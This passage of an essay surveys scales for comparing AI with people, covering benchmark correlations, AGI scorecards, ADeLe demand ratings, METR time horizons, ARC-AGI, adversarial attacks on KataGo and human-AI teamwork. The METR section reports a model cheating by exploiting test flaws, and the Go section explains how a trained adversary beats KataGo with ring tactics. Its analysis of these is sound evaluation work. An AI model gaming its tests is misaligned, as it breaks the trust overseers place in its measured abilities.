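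The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. If a sample contained many such specialists, each good at a different game, the correlations would largely disappear. The ECI includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. This sensibly avoids unreliable estimates, but it also excludes systems that do only one thing. The general factor therefore describes models that developers have tried to make general.

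Epoch saw the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5 no longer has that weakness. ProPakistani reports that it scored 87% and 88% on the two parts of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The improvement may have come from a separate investment in mathematics or from a general advance, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

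Developers could investigate why benchmark scores correlate by training a model on one subject and measuring the effect on others, which is much easier than doing the same with children. Laboratories presumably have such results, though competition gives them a reason to keep the details private. Epoch suggests another test, finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for and checking whether it correlates with the rest. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. SuperARC, on which several newer models did worse than older ones, might be such a benchmark, but its scores are hard to interpret.

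Some critics think the search for a common capacity is unnecessary. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, show that models' results on ARC-AGI do not match their results on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They propose measuring a model's generality directly, as its average performance over the range of tasks that matter, without assuming that an inner quantity called intelligence explains it. (The votes also reward style and friendliness, so a mismatch with a puzzle test is not very surprising.)

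An average doesn't show where a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues also look at how success falls as tasks get harder. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equal numbers of tasks at each level. One model solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. Another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but only the first is predictable. Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes are less spread out across difficulty levels, gives the first model about 0.31 and the second about 0.15. But a third model that solved only the tasks up to level 1 would get about 3.5, so the measure makes sense only alongside the average. Calculating that average also requires weighting each task by how often it comes up.

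### No people in the sample

As long as developers keep building broad models in similar ways, a buyer can use a model's overall score as a fairly good guide to how it will do on an untested task, without knowing why the scores correlate. If the contingent explanation is right, the score could stop being a good guide when developers change their priorities.

None of this places people on the scale, because none of these samples included humans. Epoch estimates even the difficulty of each benchmark from AI results alone. One could put a person's scores into the formula, but the result might depend entirely on which scores one used. Suppose someone who is good at visual puzzles but has little experience of machine learning gets 95% on ARC-AGI and 20% on WeirdML. The first score implies an ECI of about 159 and the second about 128, although the two benchmarks are equally difficult for AI models.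 Averaging the two gives an ECI of about 144, close to that of OpenAI's o1, but a model at that level would be expected to score a little under 50% on both benchmarks.

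## Scales on which people and AI are scored together

Several research teams have tied their scales to human performance because a scale built only from the results of AI models can't show where people stand. The teams ask how many of an educated adult's abilities a machine has, how few people could match it, how long its tasks would take a person, or how quickly it learns something new.

### The abilities of a well-educated adult

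*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, following the tradition of human testing that includes Carroll's hierarchy. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. An examiner might ask the AI to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, find a path through a maze, or say whether two made-up words rhyme. To catch invented answers, the examiner might also ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

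| Ability (marks out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

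GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The size of the gap does depend on the weights. For instance, three of the abilities concern memory. If we merged those into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 65% and GPT-4 29%.

The comparison with people is less secure, because 100% is set by definition and not by the average score of adults who took the tests. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which plenty of well-educated adults couldn't explain. An adult who had forgotten calculus and probability would lose four points. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new lasting memories of facts and events. He would have lost most of the marks for storing memories,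 yet he scored above average on a later IQ test. So some people we would all call generally intelligent fall short of the standard for general intelligence in machines.

The marks also stop at the adult level. GPT-5 gets the full 10 for mathematics, and a system that proved new theorems every day would get 10 too. The scale can show AI below or level with people, but not ahead of them, so a perfect score would not support the claim that human cognition is inferior. Without measurement invariance, a machine and a person with the same mark may not have the same ability.

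### When a strength can't make up for a weakness

GPT-5 earned more than half the marks even though it stored no long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging for this reason. Suppose one system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three abilities, and another scores 0.5 on each. The first system has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.6 compared with 0.5, but its geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) is 0, while the second system's is 0.5.

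Both are cases of the generalised mean of *n* scores,

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. In the example, the two systems tie when *p* is about 0.69.

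Fourati avoids picking one value of *p* by averaging the results over the range from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The scores Fourati uses for GPT-5 average one point more than those in the table.) But the method still requires choosing a range. By my calculation with the same formula, a range from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46%, because it leaves out the negative values of *p*, where GPT-5's scores are close to zero.

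The zero for storing memories causes this collapse and also makes the reported figures unstable. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0. Fourati reports 16% because the formula replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and a number a hundred times smaller would have given 10%. Fourati also imagines a future model that matches GPT-5 except for scoring 30% on storing memories. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

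Fourati argues that the weakest ability limits the whole system because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. This is true of some weaknesses, but a blind person who scored 0 on visual processing and 100% on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, a geometric mean of 0, and about 38% on Fourati's combined measure. Few people would accept either of the last two scores as a description of that person's intelligence. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job, since a surgeon needs sight but a translator doesn't.

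The geometric mean avoids Arrow's theorem only if the scores have true zeros, meaning that a 0 indicates none of the ability. GPT-4 got a 0 for reasoning because it failed a set of tests, which doesn't show that it couldn't reason at all.

Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Percentages on two different tests have no common unit, so this similarity could easily be a coincidence.

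### Rating the demands of each question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that starts by rating the questions rather than the test-takers. Each question is rated from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands. Eleven are abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are branches of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which the team calls "volume". GPT-4o, a language model, assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those that members of the team had reached by consensus.

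The team gave 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. Testing other models wouldn't change the ability either, whereas a model's ECI can shift when Epoch adds data about other models.

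ADeLe also explains failures. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its surplus in the third doesn't make up for that.

Across the 15 profiles, larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, quantities and understanding other minds, even when they were fairly small. ADeLe therefore can't rank some pairs of models unless someone decides how much weight to give each ability.

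The ADeLe Team has since used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to test with those their questions actually test. It found no overlap for nine of them. A scale that averages such benchmarks may have little to do with the abilities it is said to measure. The team also contrasts its method with scales that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. Experts assign AI systems to levels on those scales by judgement.

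ADeLe's link to people was originally a rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the levels of the knowledge scales matched stages of education, from primary school to graduate study, and that about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> could answer a question at level *l*. They extended the rule to all 18 scales without testing the questions on a sample of people. The rule doesn't always fit. In the Sally–Anne task, one of their illustrations, the challenge is to predict where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing. This task may rate 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only about one person in a thousand would pass it, yet most children can by the age of five.

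### Levels set by the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule of thumb with human results. They set a question's level by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*).

With a base *B* of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Rarity then serves as the common unit that a single scale needs for different abilities.

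Zhou and colleagues' rule would put the 1% question at level 3. Shifting every level by one keeps the order but changes the ratios. A question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at twice the level of the 1% question on the new scale (4 and 2) but not on Zhou and colleagues' scale (5 and 3). Both teams call their scales ratio scales, but whether one question is "twice as demanding" as another depends on which zero they choose.

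They also intend a doubling of demand to halve the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Log-odds are positive when success is more likely than failure, and halving them keeps them positive. A system that usually succeeded at level 1 would therefore usually succeed at every level and never reach the 50% point that defines its ability. The fitted curves do cross 50%, so they don't follow this rule.

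No test has been given to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues collected results from school tests, public reasoning tests and a large British health study, then used language models to adjust them for the world population. In one question, test-takers use a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace to work out how fast he walks. In an international sample of 15-year-olds, 19% answered it correctly. The language model has to estimate what percentage of everyone alive would do so, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and ill health.

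To check the method, the team gave language models the results of one group, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked the models to predict the results of everyone who took the same test.

| Test | Average error of the five language models | Correlation with actual results |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3 to 4 percentage points | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| PISA (15-year-olds) | 9 to 11 points | 0.76 to 0.83 |
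| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12 to 16 points | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The result on the reasoning puzzles is less impressive when compared with simply using the group's own results, unadjusted, as the prediction. On ICAR, the average error would have been 7 points, so the language models helped. On TIMSS, it would have been 13 points, with a correlation of 0.83, which means the group's own results ordered the questions better than any of the language models did. The two sets of TIMSS results may not cover exactly the same countries. The predictions worked best for countries such as the United States, England and Australia. For a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, they had almost no correlation with the actual results.

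Even small errors in the estimated share matter for hard questions, because the scale is logarithmic. Estimating a true share of 50% as 47% hardly changes the level, but estimating 4% as 1% raises it from 1.4 to 2.

The final step, from a test's participants to the whole world, can't be checked in this way, and the language models' estimates for it differ. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the reference figures by 9 points on average, and the other four models' estimates by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each other model's by at least 34 points on average.

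### Is AI furthest ahead in knowledge?

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly questions become rarer as ADeLe's ratings rise. If all 18 scales worked as intended, each extra level would divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The calibrated bases were very different:

| Demand | Calibrated base |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
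| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

From level 1 to level 5, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about a million for volume, but only 2.5 for spatial reasoning. A chart that shows a model at level 4 on both would wrongly suggest that it is equally strong at both. Questions about understanding other minds even seemed to get easier as their ratings rose, probably because too few of them were hard.

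The team reports that once the scales share a unit, current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other dimensions, but it gives no numerical levels for particular AI systems to support this. The fitted lines make the claim plausible for some abilities. At level 4, about 66 times fewer people would succeed on a knowledge question than on a comprehension question, so a model at that level on both would be much more unusual for its knowledge than for its comprehension. For attention, the lines suggest the opposite. Zhou and colleagues found that their models' attention abilities were mostly around 3 to 4, and a model at 3.5 in attention would be more unusual than one at 4.3 in knowledge.

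Rarity is also different from difficulty. Fewer than one person in 10,000 speaks Icelandic, so saying "good morning" in Icelandic would be above level 4, though toddlers in Iceland can do it. A language model trained on text in hundreds of languages will score very high on such a scale because few people have had the same exposure. Rarity also doesn't show what an ability is worth. Reciting thousands of digits of pi is far rarer than comforting a friend but much less useful.

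The choice of population also matters, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so its average is easier to match than that of healthy adults. Romero and colleagues reply that the reference group only fixes the units, as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that any group of people can then be placed on the scale. That works as long as the questions have much the same order of difficulty for everyone being measured.

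### Do people and AI find the same tasks hard?

ADeLe provides some evidence that they do. Its ratings describe demands that people can recognise, and AI models generally did worse as the ratings rose. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task that the program had not seen in training and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

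However, the program could learn a different pattern for each AI model, and it was not required to treat higher demands as harder. Its good predictions therefore show that the ratings are informative, but not that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for people and AI. Romero and colleagues cite more direct evidence from simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where measures of difficulty that make sense for people also predict language models' errors.

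When tasks are of different kinds, their order of difficulty often differs between people and AI. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for finding its way through mazes, but most people would find the maze easier. The same is true of the mugs without steam that some models got wrong in *Humanity's First Exam*. People and AI are therefore more likely to share an order of difficulty within one ability, such as adding longer and longer numbers, than across all abilities. This is a reason to report a separate score for each ability rather than a single number.

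### The length of a task

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everybody understands, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR gives an AI model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its results. In outline, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to half an hour.

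The horizon measures how long a task takes people, and the AI may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Time has a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but that doesn't make one model twice as intelligent. Suppose a task consists of many equally hard steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Its horizon would be ten times as long, even though it had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

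Zhou and colleagues separate length from difficulty because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one but require no better grasp of arithmetic. The ADeLe Team considers the time horizon very similar to its own volume scale and argues that any single dimension explains and predicts less than several together.

Cheating creates another problem. In June 2026 METR reported time horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completes four without cheating, fails three and exploits a flaw in the test on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those attempts are left out. The 50% horizon would be shorter than these tasks if cheating counts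 as failure, and longer under either of the other scoring methods.

Each of these choices can bias the score. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards a skill that the task wasn't meant to test, though finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on those it couldn't.

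### Learning efficiently

A long list of skills may simply reflect a great deal of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that engineers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, its score is an average, over a range of tasks, of

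difficulty of generalising/(prior knowledge + experience).

If two players with similar prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Taking prior knowledge into account removes some of the unfairness in comparing people with AI models that have read much of the internet. But Chollet defined quantities such as prior knowledge and experience using the lengths of computer programs, so they can't be calculated exactly and depend on a reference machine, as universal intelligence does.

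Chollet proposed measuring intelligence on human tasks, with prior knowledge limited to what people have from early childhood, such as a sense of objects and number. He did not claim that this scale would cover all possible minds. His ARC-AGI tests put a simpler version of the idea into practice. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another and has to produce the next result. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the aim, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

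People can solve all the games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works. The foundation uses the lower score to compare it with other models.

### What is being ranked?

Both results came from the same model, so the 37-point difference is due to the software around it, called the harness. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness, but someone deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra for a job cares more about the best system they can buy.

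Neither harness is obviously the right one for comparing models with people. A person playing an unfamiliar game decides what to remember without any special software. If a harness only gives a model a similar ability, testing the model without it would be like testing a person who has to forget each move. But engineers can also build knowledge of a task into a harness, and the model would then get credit for results that came partly from the harness. On Chollet's definition, that knowledge is part of what the system started with, so it should lower the system's intelligence score even if it raises its test score.

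The same question arises about people's tools. Barack and Jaegle counted a man's notebook as part of what makes him intelligent. A test could allow a person a notebook, a calculator and the internet, and allow an AI system the equivalent, or it could forbid such tools to both. Comparing an unaided person with a fully equipped AI system measures a difference in equipment as well as any difference in ability.

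In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call the usual comparison of AI with humans a category error. They think the individual person is the wrong thing to compare with AI, and argue that human intelligence is collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, institutions and the work of earlier generations, and groups can outperform even their best members.

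Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that a machine can outscore every individual without outperforming a laboratory or a profession. But comparing individuals is reasonable when the question is about individuals, as it is for an employer choosing between one worker and one AI system. Their argument also relies on the claim that AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate, which is out of date because developers now run many AI agents that divide up a job and exchange messages. Whether this amounts to the shared understanding that Rodriguez Louro and Rodger have in mind is a separate question. Even one copy of a language model draws on the collective achievement that they describe, because it has learned from text that millions of people wrote.

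A task's level on a scale of rarity can drop a lot when groups are scored instead of individuals. Suppose 5% of people can solve a puzzle, and anyone can recognise the solution. The puzzle is at level 1.3 on Romero and colleagues' base-10 scale. A random group of ten people has a 40% chance of including someone who can solve it, so the puzzle is at level 0.4 for groups of that size and practically at level 0 for groups of a hundred. An AI system that makes ten independent attempts gains in the same way if it can check its answers. Groups and AI systems both gain much less when nobody can tell which answer is right.

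## Contests and joint work between people and AI

An AI system that outscores a person may still answer some questions wrong that the person answers right. Contests and joint work help show whether this happens. If the AI answered correctly every question that the person did, the person could add nothing to its answers.

An AI system's higher score doesn't imply that a person can't improve on its answers. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 70. If the person also misses the ten questions that the AI missed, the pair can't beat 90 by choosing between their two answers. If the person gets six of those ten right, a pair that always chose the right answer when either had it would score 96.

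When a person and an AI working together beat the AI alone, that is therefore evidence that the person does better than the AI on some questions. Failure to beat the AI is much weaker evidence that the person doesn't, because the person may have had some of the answers the AI lacked without knowing when to overrule it.

### A cycle in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

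The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

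The adversary beats KataGo but otherwise plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo in turn beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and can't be ranked by who usually beats whom.

Chess-style ratings can't solve this problem. They predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, so A's odds against C should equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which is odds of 36 to 1. If KataGo beats an amateur at odds of 999 to 1, the adversary should beat that amateur at about 36,000 to 1, but it loses. So wins don't put players in a consistent order the way heat flow does with temperatures.

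A defender of a single ranking can instead rank players by their average results against a field of opponents. In a field of KataGo, the adversary and ten amateurs, KataGo beats ten of its eleven opponents and the adversary beats one, which seems the right order. But with only one amateur, each of the three players has one win. The average depends on who takes part, just as an overall score depends on the weights.

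If beating each opponent counts as a separate task, KataGo doesn't dominate amateurs even at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

The contest was uneven, however. Nobody has trained a program over a huge number of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a program might find blind spots too. A champion who lost a ring of stones would also be more careful in the next game, while the copy of KataGo could not learn from its defeats. The experiment therefore partly measures the difference between a player that keeps learning and one that has stopped.

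### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The new versions soon beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against one of the new versions at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had done more than twice as much of the special practice, and also tested two other defences. A newly trained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Another won 91%, though with KataGo searching less, by using a different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. After the developers added examples of both tricks to the practice positions, another adversary won 56% of its games against the May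 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and a new adversary learned to beat KataGo. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps. Finally, the team built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from the one the leading programs use. It also lost to the ring attack, although *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates its strength as just below superhuman.

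Human players find these rings much alike and about equally easy to handle. KataGo's developer said in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the results, that the attacks on the arms-race version and the transformer were still attacks on rings. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general lesson that a novice picks up from a short explanation.

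Tseng and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in April 2025 and still reported that no defence had withstood adversaries trained against it. Later versions of KataGo may do better, but testing this would require training new adversaries against them, since every defence did well against the old ones.

### Where the errors fall

Researchers can also compare errors without a contest, by giving people and machines the same items. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, and corrects it for the share that their accuracies would produce by chance, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

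*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

For the AI with 90 correct answers and the person with 70, the chance share is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66.

| AI's ten errors that the person gets right | Both right | Both wrong | *κ* | Best possible score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 0.41 | 90 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 0.06 | 96 |
| 7 | 63 | 3 | 0 | 97 |

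Even in the top row, where the AI does at least as well as the person on every question, *κ* is only 0.41. A person with 30 errors and a machine with 10 can't fail on all the same items, so a low *κ* means little unless we also know each one's accuracy.

Geirhos and his colleagues found that image-recognition networks with different designs made very similar errors, while the agreement between networks' errors and people's was little better than chance. In a 2021 follow-up, the best networks matched or beat people on most sets of distorted images. Their errors still differed from people's, although training on many more images often narrowed the difference. A network could therefore have higher overall accuracy than people and still fail on images that people recognised.

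Language models might overlap more with people, since they learn from what people write. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models share a well-known human bias in logic. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and the models tended to accept them too.

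When people and models share a bias, their errors overlap more, but models can still make errors that people wouldn't, like those of the models that miscounted mugs. Models' errors overlap more with one another's than with people's. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, the figure would have been 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. A person may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model is, even if the person is less accurate than both.

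### Strange failures and fair comparisons

Adversarial examples cause some of the oddest machine errors. They are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network labels them as something else. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus have taken them as evidence that the networks' understanding is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree. They cite a 2019 finding by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks respond consistently to real patterns in these images that people can't see. They argue that a mind with a different design should fail in different places, so confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle reveals a blind spot but doesn't show that the system is stupid. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success, so a high IQ score doesn't show that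 a system has the other abilities that such a score suggests in a person.

They also suggest that if intelligence were one-dimensional, one such mistake would place the machine far below us. That is true only on a Guttman scale, a very strict kind of scale on which anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. Most defenders of a common scale have an average in mind, and an average can stay high despite a few silly mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a good defence of an AI system's ability, but a weaker objection to the linear model than they think.

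A strange failure does count against the claim that AI dominates people, if people reliably succeed on the same task. This is where fairness matters most. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished what a system can do in principle (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). A machine may fail, or a person may, for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. He proposed three remedies:

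- Limit the machine as people are limited. A network takes in every pixel of a picture, while human eyes can't detect very faint patterns, so a fair test might blur the machine's input.
- Limit people as the machine is limited. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the picture looks like coloured static. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice for adversarial images, and they picked the machine's label more often than chance would explain.
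- Adapt the task to each of them, as researchers do when they test the same ability in different species.

Changing the test conditions for either people or machines can narrow a gap between them. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues gave neural networks an imitation of the human retina and made adversarial images to fool them. People who saw these images for less than a tenth of a second also made more errors.

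Firestone's conditions help to decide whether a failure is real, and under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule, little follows even from a real one. The conditions suit someone who wants to know whether two minds work alike, but a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program has no reason to blur the program's images to meet them.

### What people add to a machine's answers

The largest survey of joint work, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

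The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.23 means a random result from the better partner alone beats a random result from the combination about 56% of the time. When people were better than the AI, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

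Two of the experiments used the same procedure on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

On the bird images, the pairs did better than either partner alone, so people and the AI must have made mistakes on different images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of images (0.27 × 0.19), and a pair that always trusted whichever partner was right would score about 95%, fairly close to what the actual pairs scored.

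By the same reasoning, the pairs judging hotel reviews could have scored 88%, but they did worse than the AI alone. The possible 15-point gain over the AI doesn't show that people had that much knowledge to add, because someone who tossed a coin for each review would also be right on about half of the AI's errors, and nobody could tell which half. Knowledge helps a pair only if someone can recognise it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

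Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence, made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. Combinations of people and AI lost on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They seemed to gain on creating things such as texts and images, though with only 34 results the gain could have been chance. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance so that people and the AI each did the parts they were best at.

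So the losses show that people who could overrule a better machine did it poorly, not that the AI dominated people. This result reflects how their joint work was arranged as much as it reflects either partner.

Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but the same pattern has appeared in experiments with these models. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

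Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap in 2025, when they asked about 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked. The people consulting models often left out important details or ignored good suggestions. The gap was mainly a failure of communication, and would appear even if the models had no medical knowledge beyond a doctor's.

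Recent studies of creative and professional work often don't test the AI on its own. In a 2025 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, and individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Because the AI never worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the people added anything to its ideas.

### Human–computer teams in chess

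In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculation, which the computers now did for both players. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited their win to their skill in directing the computers and concluded that a good process could matter more than either a strong player or a strong computer.

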